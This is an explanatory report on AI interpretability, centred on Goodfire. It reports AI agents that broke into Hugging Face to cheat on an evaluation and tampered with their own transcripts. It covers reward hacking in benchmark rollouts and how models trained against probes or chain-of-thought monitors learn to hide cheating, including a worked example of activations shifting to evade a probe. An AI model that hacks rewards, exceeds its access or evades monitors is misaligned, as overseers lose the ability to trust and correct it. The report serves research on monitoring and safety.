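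Many safety researchers object to this kind of training regardless of benchmark scores. A probe is useful for monitoring because nobody has trained the model to satisfy it. Once the model's reward depends on the probe, the model may learn to keep the bad behaviour and change whatever the probe detects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique".

Labenz gave McGrath and Balsam an example from OpenAI, whose researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. Cheating fell at first but came back with longer training. By then the reasoning no longer mentioned it, so the researchers could no longer use it to detect cheating.

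Activations can change in the same way. For example, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a threshold of 1 gives the activations (2, 1, 0) a score of 2.0, so it fires. If training pushes that score down directly, the activations can shift to (1.3, 0.1, 1.5), which score 0.86, below the threshold. The concept could now be encoded in the third number, which the probe ignores but later layers can still read.

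McGrath agrees that training through the probe like this fails, and calls it "absolutely the dumbest thing you could possibly do". In Goodfire's method, the trained model instead receives a single score for each revision, which carries much less information than a gradient about how to change its activations. The probe also reads the frozen copy, so the trained model can't fool it just by changing its own activations. It would have to write false text that the frozen Gemma represents as true, and McGrath argues that telling the truth is easier to learn.

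The results support him in this case. Prasad and colleagues checked the trained model against Gemini's web searches, and actual hallucinations fell along with the probe's warnings. Using the probes to choose revisions also worked about as well with the trained model's activations as with the frozen copy's, although the training did not require this. McGrath said that when Goodfire pushed the training too far, the model became incoherent before it learned to evade the probe. But the published run lasted 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues write that further optimisation could change the outcome.

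FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published a broader set of experiments a few days later. McGrath said it found that training through the probe fails immediately and that the probe has to be accurate, since a poor one puts little pressure on the model to change its behaviour. Balsam added that some of FAR.AI's setups did lead models to hide the behaviour. The outcome therefore depends on details such as where the probe sits, how accurate it is and how long the training lasts.

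The essay on intentional design drew scepticism in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought that splitting the gradient into components and choosing among them might be different in kind from punishing a model for bad thoughts, but wasn't sure the difference mattered. Another answered that it would matter only if Goodfire could identify and correctly interpret every component, and that because it can't, the pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. A third compared the proposal to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

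Using a frozen copy doesn't resolve this second objection, because selecting parts of a gradient means intervening in the model that is learning. Sparse dictionaries leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and the model could learn unwanted behavior through that part. McGrath replies that Goodfire has found ways to modify the gradient that training has not bypassed in its experiments so far. Outsiders can't test this claim because the algorithms are unpublished. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire withholds some work for commercial reasons and so that it can retreat if a technique proves dangerous.

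In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter partly defends rewarding internal states. People seem to have an innate reward that responds to believing a friend is happy or suffering, even when the friend is far away. That reward depends on an internal state, yet compassion doesn't wear off with age. The commenter concludes that some ways of rewarding internal states could be safe, but that finding them would require a theory nobody has yet, and probably a different kind of work from Goodfire's.

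McGrath also discusses how this affects safety testing. Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a final check on its models, but a check is less reliable if developers have already trained against it. Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Testing happens once, before release, so it can use slower tools that take more compute, such as decoders that answer questions about activations, or agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath admits that this protects the test only as far as the tools differ, and the most successful ones so far share the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.

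Much depends on whether anyone can check the behaviour without the probe. For hallucinations, a web search can show whether a claim is false, so a team would notice if the model began to evade the probe. Deception is harder to check because the probe may be one of the few ways to detect it, and a model that had learned to evade the probe would look the same as an honest one. Balsam said in March that he wouldn't recommend these techniques for making a model less deceptive, and McGrath said nobody should yet use them to train a frontier model.

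By August, Balsam was describing the evidence as mixed. Models sometimes evade the probe, and he suggested that a probe might survive short preference training but not long reinforcement learning. He thinks training several cooperating agents on a shared reward would be a bad idea. But he rejects a general ban, because he sees no plausible way to align AI models without shaping what they learn. He also thinks monitoring could be enough only if models stay fixed after release. If they keep learning while people use them, he argues, controlling the training is the only option left.

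## Are the products still built on sparse dictionaries?

The products are mostly no longer built on sparse dictionaries. Silico still includes sparse autoencoders, but AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists them alongside probes, causal analysis and data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to training examples. Most of the detectors Goodfire has published since its work for Rakuten read a model's activations directly. Dictionary features helped less with detection than researchers had hoped, and most of Goodfire's partners wanted detection. In autumn 2026, Goodfire's researchers argued that a model's neurons are readable enough to study without a dictionary.

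### Detection with and without a dictionary

The main argument for putting a dictionary between a model and a probe is that it can reduce the labelled data the probe needs. A probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights to learn, and with a hundred labelled examples it can easily fit patterns that are peculiar to those examples. If a dictionary already contains a feature for the property of interest, the probe needs only a few weights.

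*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) built its probes on this reasoning. It took a model's activations at the last token of each prompt and passed them through an autoencoder's encoder. It then trained a classifier on the few features, out of thousands, that best separated the two classes. Competing probes were trained on the raw activations of the same token.

The researchers tested dictionary probes in conditions where a dictionary ought to help, such as very few examples, mislabelled examples, or test data unlike the training data. The probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets. But a practitioner doesn't know in advance which method will do best, so a more useful test is to add dictionary probes to a set of ordinary methods, pick whichever does best on validation data, and see whether results on new data improve. They did not improve consistently.

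One reason is that an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features give a probe no new information and omit whatever the dictionary fails to capture. A dictionary can still make a pattern easier to learn from few examples, but that advantage shrinks as examples accumulate, and language models have made examples very cheap to produce.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports better results for dictionaries. Its best dictionary probes used each feature's highest activation in a text, and they beat ordinary probes on raw activations. This makes sense for a property that appears only briefly. If a phone number takes up 10 tokens of a 500-token message, the activations at the last token may carry little trace of it, but the highest activation of a phone-number feature still reflects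 it. Taking the maximum of each raw activation makes less sense, because every number in the residual stream mixes many concepts and the maximums come from unrelated tokens.

The OpenAI researchers also tried the values that the encoder computes before it sets the weak ones to zero, and these worked equally well. So the benefit seems to come from having a good set of directions to read along, and sparsity was not needed for it. When some extra computation was acceptable, the researchers preferred to add a description of the monitoring task to the prompt and probe the resulting activations.

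Clean concepts should help most when transferring to new kinds of data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested this on whether a question can be answered from the information given (answerability). Probes on the residual stream did better than features on the kind of data the probes had trained on, but both were erratic on other datasets. The advantage that Goodfire found for dictionary probes at Rakuten therefore remains an exception. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the field more bluntly, saying that attempts to use feature maps for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods, and that different teams mapping the same model got different maps.

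This benefit is modest, and to get it a provider has to train a separate dictionary for each model and usually for each layer. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting the training data for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. Three billion tokens of text produced about 33 terabytes of activations, and Goodfire had to modify the software that serves the model to move them off the GPUs. By contrast, a probe for one property needs activations from perhaps a few thousand texts.

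Goodfire's staff now also criticize sparse autoencoders for assuming that a concept is a single direction, which can only be stronger or weaker. Suppose a vision model represents which way an animal is facing as a point on a circle. Two numbers describe any point on it, but an autoencoder has to cover the circle with many separate features, each for a narrow range of angles, and turning up one of them doesn't rotate the animal. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its August interview with Balsam, Goodfire has developed *block-sparse featurizers* that drop the single-direction assumption. They switch on small groups of directions together, so a rabbit occupies a few dimensions, with its ears in one place and its face in another. These are still learned dictionaries, but they no longer offer one slider per concept.

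### A signal for cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) is an example of the simpler approach. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task without doing what the person who set it wanted, for example by stealing the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire opens with the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and describes the break-in as reconnaissance for cheating on an evaluation.

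Goodfire ran three of the most capable open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task). These rates depend on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire describes it as models recognising that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying solutions word for word from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Most people would call copying cheating, but an agent that suspects there are hidden tests and still writes an honest solution has done nothing wrong. If Goodfire counted such cases, its rates overstate the problem.

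To find the signal, Goodfire took simple synthetic examples of code and used *difference in means*, the same cheap baseline that beat dictionary features at steering in AxBench:

$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{hack}} - \bar{x}_{\text{honest}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{hack}}$ is the average activation over examples of cheating and $\bar{x}_{\text{honest}}$ the average over examples without it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had three, and the averages were (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.2, −0.2). The direction is then (0.6, 0, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1, 1) from a new text scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along it, while (0.5, 3, 0.1) from another text scores 0.38. The second number doesn't affect either score because its average was the same in both sets of examples.

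A direction found this way could easily track something incidental about the code, such as the presence of tests. To check, Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-translation system that used a faint signal to hide information it would need later. Both are about gaming a metric, and neither is code, so the direction seems to capture something general.

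But both passages describe cheating rather than show it as it happens. Apollo Research raised the same worry about its deception probe. An agent that is reviewing a colleague's code for shortcuts, or reading a news story about the Hugging Face attack, might set off the signal without doing anything wrong. The title's claim that models "know" they are hacking also goes a little beyond the evidence, which is a direction in the activations that tends to be strong when they hack.

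The usual way to catch an agent cheating is to have a second language model read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases these monitors miss and that they generalise well beyond the examples used to train them. It notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and that newer models seem better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. But it also cites research arguing that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it isn't a faithful record.

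A probe can catch cheating that a monitor misses and still be the weaker detector. Suppose 100 rollouts involve cheating, the monitor catches 80, and the probe catches 70, including 10 that the monitor missed. Together they catch 90. A company that can run both therefore benefits from the probe whichever is stronger, and the probe needs very little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. The alternative is to have a language model check every transcript. Goodfire illustrates this with Anthropic's recent investigation of security incidents, which covered 481 million transcripts. At only 2,000 tokens each, the language model would read nearly a trillion tokens.

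Goodfire suggests using the probes during training to stop a run while the model is cheating, or to find and fix broken tasks that encourage cheating. In November it used probe signals as training rewards. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire had tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

### Monitors and rare events

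Detecting misuse by a model's users is harder for the same kind of detector. In September, Goodfire joined Hugging Face and Base Labs, the research arm of the model-hosting company Baseten, in a project to publish methods for training, evaluating and monitoring open-weight models. TecnoAndroid reports that the project responds to the more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that have been altered to remove their refusals. In October, Goodfire released monitors for models running on Baseten.

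A hosting company can run such monitors because it can read the activations of the models it operates. Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid the monitors, as they can avoid Ember's filters.

Press accounts give two different sets of figures for the monitors. In one they catch 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flag 8.7% of good ones, and in the other they catch 93% and wrongly flag 5.5%. Both could describe the same detector with different thresholds, because lowering a threshold catches more bad sessions and also flags more good ones. They could equally come from different tests. For a customer, the difference matters far more than one percentage point of detection suggests. Suppose that a host handles a million sessions and 1 in 1,000 is bad:

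| Caught and false-alarm rates | Bad sessions caught | Good sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% and 5.5% | 930 of 1,000 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 94% and 8.7% | 940 of 1,000 | 86,913 | 1.1% |

The looser setting catches ten more bad sessions at the price of almost 32,000 extra false alarms. Even at the stricter setting, about 59 of every 60 flagged sessions are innocent, so blocking them automatically would be a terrible idea. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

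$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.93 \times 0.001}{0.93 \times 0.001 + 0.055 \times 0.999} \approx 0.017$$

Most flagged sessions are false alarms because there are so many good sessions to misjudge. If half of all sessions were bad, as in the lowest of Goodfire's reward-hacking measurements, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A probe that is nearly useless for making final judgments about user traffic could therefore be quite reliable in a training run where cheating is common.

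For rare events, the usual solution is to run a second, more expensive check on only the flagged sessions. Suppose a language model does this check, confirming 95% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones. It confirms about 884 of the 930 bad sessions the probe flagged and wrongly flags about 549 of the 54,945 good ones. Now 62% of the final alarms are correct, and the language model has read less than 6% of the traffic. It can't recover the 70 bad sessions that the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be low. The calculation also assumes that the language model doesn't share the probe's mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent sessions, the gain is smaller.

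The large developers have built systems like this. Anthropic found that a linear probe on a model's activations detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computing, and that it worked well as a first stage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises the production system that followed. A probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage (the match with the Baseten figure is a coincidence). The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%, so the second stage clears more than 99% of the conversations it examines. It uses about a fortieth of the computing of the classifier it replaced. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak.

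Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for detecting requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy at low cost. Google has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

Google also found that the simplest kind of probe, trained on short prompts and averaged over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs. Suppose a probe scores each token, with 5 for tokens in a harmful request and 0 for the rest, and raises an alarm when the average passes 0.5. A 20-token request inside a 100-token prompt gives an average of 1, which raises the alarm. The same request inside a 100,000-token document gives an average of 0.001, which doesn't. Google fixed this by having each part of the probe use its single highest-scoring token instead of a weighted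 average, so that longer inputs don't dilute the score.

Wording causes other errors. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, researchers trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as emergencies. The sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" set off a probe, while jokes about serious subjects lowered its score. Combining a probe with a language-model monitor worked better than using either alone, as it did at Google. The researchers estimated that the probe used about a millionth of the monitor's computation.

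None of these systems needs a catalogue of labelled features, and a company that wants a few specific detectors has little reason to pay for one. A catalogue is still more useful for discovery, when nobody yet knows which property to look for. Goodfire next targeted this use of dictionaries with its work on neurons.

### Back to the neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. Sparse autoencoders exist largely because researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a belief Cammarata had helped to build. He co-wrote a well-known 2020 study of individual neurons in an image model, and in 2023 he started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically, which could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

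The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, that fired for both cats and cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and saw a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share when seen from the right angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that, after criticism, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

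Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization*: a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it. Under superposition, a network would instead put concepts together because they are unrelated and so rarely appear together. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it a mixture of unrelated concepts. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on words with "pr", on scrambled-looking web addresses and on some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when he decoded them, and so did the translation of the Bengali.

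Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's essay at length and gives its main numbers. Like Transluce, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative directions, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single dominant role, though many also have minor side meanings. Roughly 7% combine two related roles, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

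In this kind of interpretation, a clever person can invent a common theme for almost any two things, so a description is useful when it predicts cases its author hadn't looked at. The V-shape description does reasonably well by that standard, since it covers pool tables and bullet trains. The companion paper applies the same test on a larger scale.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that sends each token through only part of its network. The co-authors include Cammarata and Goodfire's McGrath, who set out the design of the company's first dictionaries. They asked three questions about the neurons.

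On every pass through the model, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, for example from 2.00 to about 2.06. This means that a neuron has most of its effect in the extreme few per cent of its range. It doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the network is useless, because the neurons that stay on change from token to token. A small rise in average loss can also hide damage to rarely used skills.

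To decide whether two texts activate a neuron for the same reason, the team traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger effect on the model than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers agree that some neurons really are polysemantic.

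AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, a description as vague as "places in the western United States" would still separate most of them from random text. The test would need passages about Utah to show that the description is too broad.

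The simulation test is more demanding. The team switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, then put back activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description alone. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The simulation covers only strong activations, where the descriptions are most accurate, but the model also depends on those most. In a final test, models used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection did.

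Outside Goodfire, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Two of the researchers had led AxBench, and the code comes from Transluce. They traced how neurons combine to produce an answer. On a test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the answer by editing them. This supports the view that neurons are workable units, though it doesn't settle whether each has one meaning.

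### Why other researchers were less impressed

People at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability praised Cammarata's essay enthusiastically, and one called it perhaps a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, was also sceptical.

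The definition matters because readers compared 1.7% in 2023 with 90% in 2026, and Mowshowitz points out that the models and criteria behind those figures differ. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four points either way. But the 2023 project used much weaker AI tools, and a looser standard for what counts as one meaning would raise the share even if the neurons were no clearer. The essay and its companion paper come from the same company, and neither had been peer reviewed when these reactions appeared.

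Nanda's other objection would still apply with better measurements. Understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Correct descriptions of each neuron would not hint at the plan. Cammarata's answer is to map everything, because each explained neuron constrains the explanation of its neighbours. He expects this to be easier than finding a fuzzy concept such as deception among many unexplained neurons. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative.

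If he is even roughly right, a provider no longer needs to train a dictionary before it can offer a searchable map of a model's internals, because the neurons come with the weights. It can still sell the descriptions, which take a lot of computing to produce for a large model, and the agents that run the experiments. Transluce chose neurons over a dictionary in 2024, partly to save money, and Goodfire has now published a browsable atlas of neurons alongside its paper.

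Neurons look less promising as customer controls of the kind Ember once offered. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive one, and says that neurons for such specific feelings and social cues are among the most common. A company running a customer-service chatbot has no use for a control that specific. The behaviours that customers do want to adjust, such as flattery or formality, are probably spread over many neurons, since even subject-verb agreement took about a hundred. Adjusting one neuron can also have unwanted effects. Turning down the V-shape neuron to make an image model less likely to detect cars would also affect cats and fox faces, even if the grouping makes sense to a researcher. Edits to single neurons seem better suited to narrow faults with an identifiable cause, like the neuron whose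 activation rose too weakly with the number of drinks.

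## Who pays for this work, and what does that do to open tools?

Investors pay for Goodfire's work. Transluce is a nonprofit, the organisation behind Neuronpedia accepts donations, and Google and Alibaba give away dictionaries for open models that they built for other reasons. AI labs became involved too in November 2026, when OpenAI gave Goodfire's researchers access to its internal systems and the press reported that OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire.

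### Investors and nonprofits

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025, when Anthropic was one of the investors, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) lists B Capital as the lead investor in the last round, with Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the new ones. (The headline contradicts the article, which gives $150 million.)

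Goodfire announced the round on 5 February, the same month it closed Ember, and said it would spend the money on research, the next generation of its core product, and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. Yan-David Erlich of B Capital was previously an executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs. He said he had watched thousands of teams there struggle to understand why their models behaved as they did. Like Silico's intended customers, those teams train their own models, whereas Ember's customers used one that Meta had trained.

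The three rounds add up to $207 million. At Silico's launch price of $12,000 per seat per year, Goodfire would need to sell 17,250 one-year seats to take in that amount, before paying for staff or computing. It would need about 200 custom projects if each cost $1 million. Investors also expect to get back several times what they put in. Goodfire therefore has a strong reason to look for customers who train large models and can pay for large projects.

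Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors have to weigh that purpose alongside the shareholders' returns, and generally only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The directors can turn down a profitable deal that would harm the purpose, but they don't have to. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, so a customer can learn little from this legal form about how a company will treat open research.

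Transluce has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities. It can earn money, but it has no owners to distribute profits to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's purpose as steering the development of AI in the public interest, which includes building open tools and supporting independent oversight. A lab could buy shares in Goodfire but not in Transluce, although it could hire Transluce's staff.

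### What Goodfire takes from open projects

Goodfire built Ember on Meta's public Llama weights and a public dataset of chat conversations. The company's more recent work relies even more on open projects. The best-documented case involves Olmo, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

The institute, known as Ai2, described the case in September 2026. Goodfire wanted to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. A dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, and nobody can predict by reading them what the model will learn.

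Goodfire needed much more than a finished model for this. Ai2 publishes Dolci, the preference data it used to train Olmo 3, as well as intermediate versions of the model, the training recipes and the evaluation suite. Goodfire could change one component, retrain the model, and compare the result with Ai2's own version.

Preference training had made Olmo generally more capable but also more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this increased willingness to training pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested targeted changes meant to reduce the problem while keeping Olmo's other gains.

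The method also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. Dolci contains a cluster of fan-fiction prompts about characters who relax in a pond and kill the fish by passing gas, and preference training had made Olmo more willing to write such stories. This example is harmless, but a test suite covers only the behaviours its designers thought of, while a search through the training data can also find others.

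Ai2 has an interest in showing that its open releases are useful, so its account is partly an advertisement. The study's dependence on Olmo is still easy to verify. To run the study without Olmo, a company would have to train and document a comparable model itself or get a developer to share its private training data.

Goodfire's work also benefits people who use open models and data. Anyone who trains on Dolci can now look for the pairs that weakened Olmo's safeguards, and can check Goodfire's claims about them because the data is public. Goodfire's neuron study is useful in a similar way, since it describes the neurons of an Alibaba model that anyone can download.

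Goodfire draws on universities for staff as well as methods. Leon Bergen, a main author on the Olmo study, is a researcher at Goodfire and an associate professor at UC San Diego. His Olmo work is public, so in this case the arrangement added to what other academics can read. Any loss to open research is harder to see, because it would consist of papers that researchers never write or methods that their employer keeps private.

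### What Goodfire has released and what it has kept

Goodfire has made these things public:

- the weights of its dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B;
- its Evo 2 dictionary, which two outside groups have tested;
- predictions for about 4.25 million genetic variants, free to browse and download;
- papers on hallucination training, on neurons and on its work with scientific partners, along with the method it used on Olmo;
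- a browsable atlas of neurons.

It has kept or withdrawn others:

- Ember's feature labels, contrastive search and AutoSteer;
- the features it removed from its dictionaries as harmful, which safety researchers could request;
- the improved steering method that it had planned to describe in early 2025, and that was still missing from its blog that September;
- the algorithms that choose which lessons a model takes from a training example;
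- Silico, which it has sold by subscription.

Goodfire publishes most of its results but does not release most of the tools that a customer might pay for. The main exception is the Llama dictionaries, which Goodfire released while it was still selling access to them through Ember.

McGrath has given two reasons for withholding work: commercial advantage and the option of retreating if a technique proves dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters. Both could apply to the training algorithms, since a method for choosing what a model learns could also be used to teach it something harmful. The safety reason is much less convincing for Ember's labels, because Goodfire had already removed the features it considered harmful, and a label such as "Whales and their characteristics" is harmless. Goodfire hasn't explained why it left the labels out.

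Google and Alibaba could publish their dictionaries at little commercial cost because neither sells access to features. The dictionaries also make their open models more attractive to researchers. If Goodfire had published its weights, labels and search together, it would have given away its product. What a company sells seems to explain its openness better than its stated commitment to research does, although Google's and Alibaba's motives are also partly a guess.

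### Why useful services close

Judging by the available figures, Ember seems to have sold badly, though Goodfire has never said so. One seven-figure custom project would bring in at least as much as 20 organisations using Ember at its rate limit around the clock.

The people who lost most when Ember closed had paid very little for it. Berg and colleagues' TruthfulQA comparison, for example, would have cost less than a dollar. Ember saved such researchers from needing GPUs worth many thousands of dollars, but Goodfire could collect only a tiny part of that value. A company can charge more for such a service, subsidise it as advertising, or close it.

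Nonprofits also stop working on tools. Transluce now puts more effort into Docent than into Monitor, which makes sense because many more developers need to read agents' transcripts than to edit the neurons of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

Transluce published Monitor's code under a permissive licence, so researchers can revive it without asking permission, and anyone with the budget could in principle reproduce its descriptions. Goodfire also preserved part of Ember by releasing the dictionary weights, but the labels and search functions went offline with the service.

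### Is commercial money good for open research?

The best argument for commercial funding is scale. Goodfire says it has run its methods on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, while most open work on steering uses models with 1 to 70 billion. Results from small models may not hold for the large ones people rely on, and testing this takes paid engineers.

At the price per neuron that Transluce paid for Llama 3.1 8B, describing the neurons in a model with ten million of them would cost about $460,000, and a researcher would need to repeat the work for the next model. The price per neuron may have fallen since 2024, but the newer method, in which AI agents run experiments on each neuron, involves far more work than writing a description.

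Investigating incidents also takes engineering. When outside researchers examined OpenAI's role in the attack on Hugging Face, they spent a total of six days on site and had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Silico, which is backed by a company, and Docent, which is backed by a nonprofit, are attempts to make this kind of analysis more reliable, and either would help an investigator.

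Goodfire's revenue hasn't paid for its scale so far. Balsam said in August that Silico wasn't making significant money, so investors are still covering much of the cost. They are funding research in the expectation of large sales later. A company in this position has to choose its research topics partly by guessing who will buy.

Customers' needs have already shaped what Goodfire worked on. It compared dictionary probes with ordinary ones because Rakuten needed a detector for personal data, and its free predictions for genetic variants came out of work with Mayo Clinic. Both are useful to outsiders. Nobody paid for a careful test of when steering beats prompting, though it would have been just as useful to Ember's users. Academics did that work instead. Their results were unflattering to steering, and a company selling it had little reason to look for them.

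Grants can also pay for large public projects when a funder wants them. Ai2 trains families of models and publishes the data, code and intermediate versions without selling interpretability, and that took far more computing than training a dictionary does. Open interpretability seems to lack a funder willing to keep a service like Ember running after the papers are out. Neuronpedia is the closest to such a service, with a limit of 240 steering requests an hour.

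### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

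According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it commercially in some other way. That price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The two sides didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers.

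The size of the offer gives an idea of the pressure on a company like Goodfire. If the $1.25 billion valuation included the new money, the February investors bought 12% of the company for $150 million. At $5 billion, that share would have been worth $600 million within months. Goodfire's leaders turned the offer down, so they either expected more from independence or had other reasons that aren't in the reports.

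The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee whose essay argues that neurons are readable without a dictionary. Other interpretability researchers were sceptical of the essay. A buyer's enthusiasm can decide which method gets funded, even though it is poor evidence that the method works.

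A sale to OpenAI would have affected people who use open tools mainly through what OpenAI did afterward. OpenAI could have stopped Goodfire from publishing or working with other developers, or it could have paid for far more research. Dictionaries and papers that were already public would have remained available, which is a good reason for researchers to prefer public releases to hosted services, whoever owns the company.

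Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup, IT之家 reports. That was 2% of the $50 million round, too little to give it control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that the investment reflected the importance the company placed on understanding models' internal mechanisms.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and METR (which measures what AI agents can do and how they misbehave). Staff from the four organisations get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems to examine safeguards and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend).

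The programme followed Altman's promise in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic had already pledged to let such evaluators in. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments of safety controls.

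Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. The four assignments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Who receives the findings | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI and the public | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
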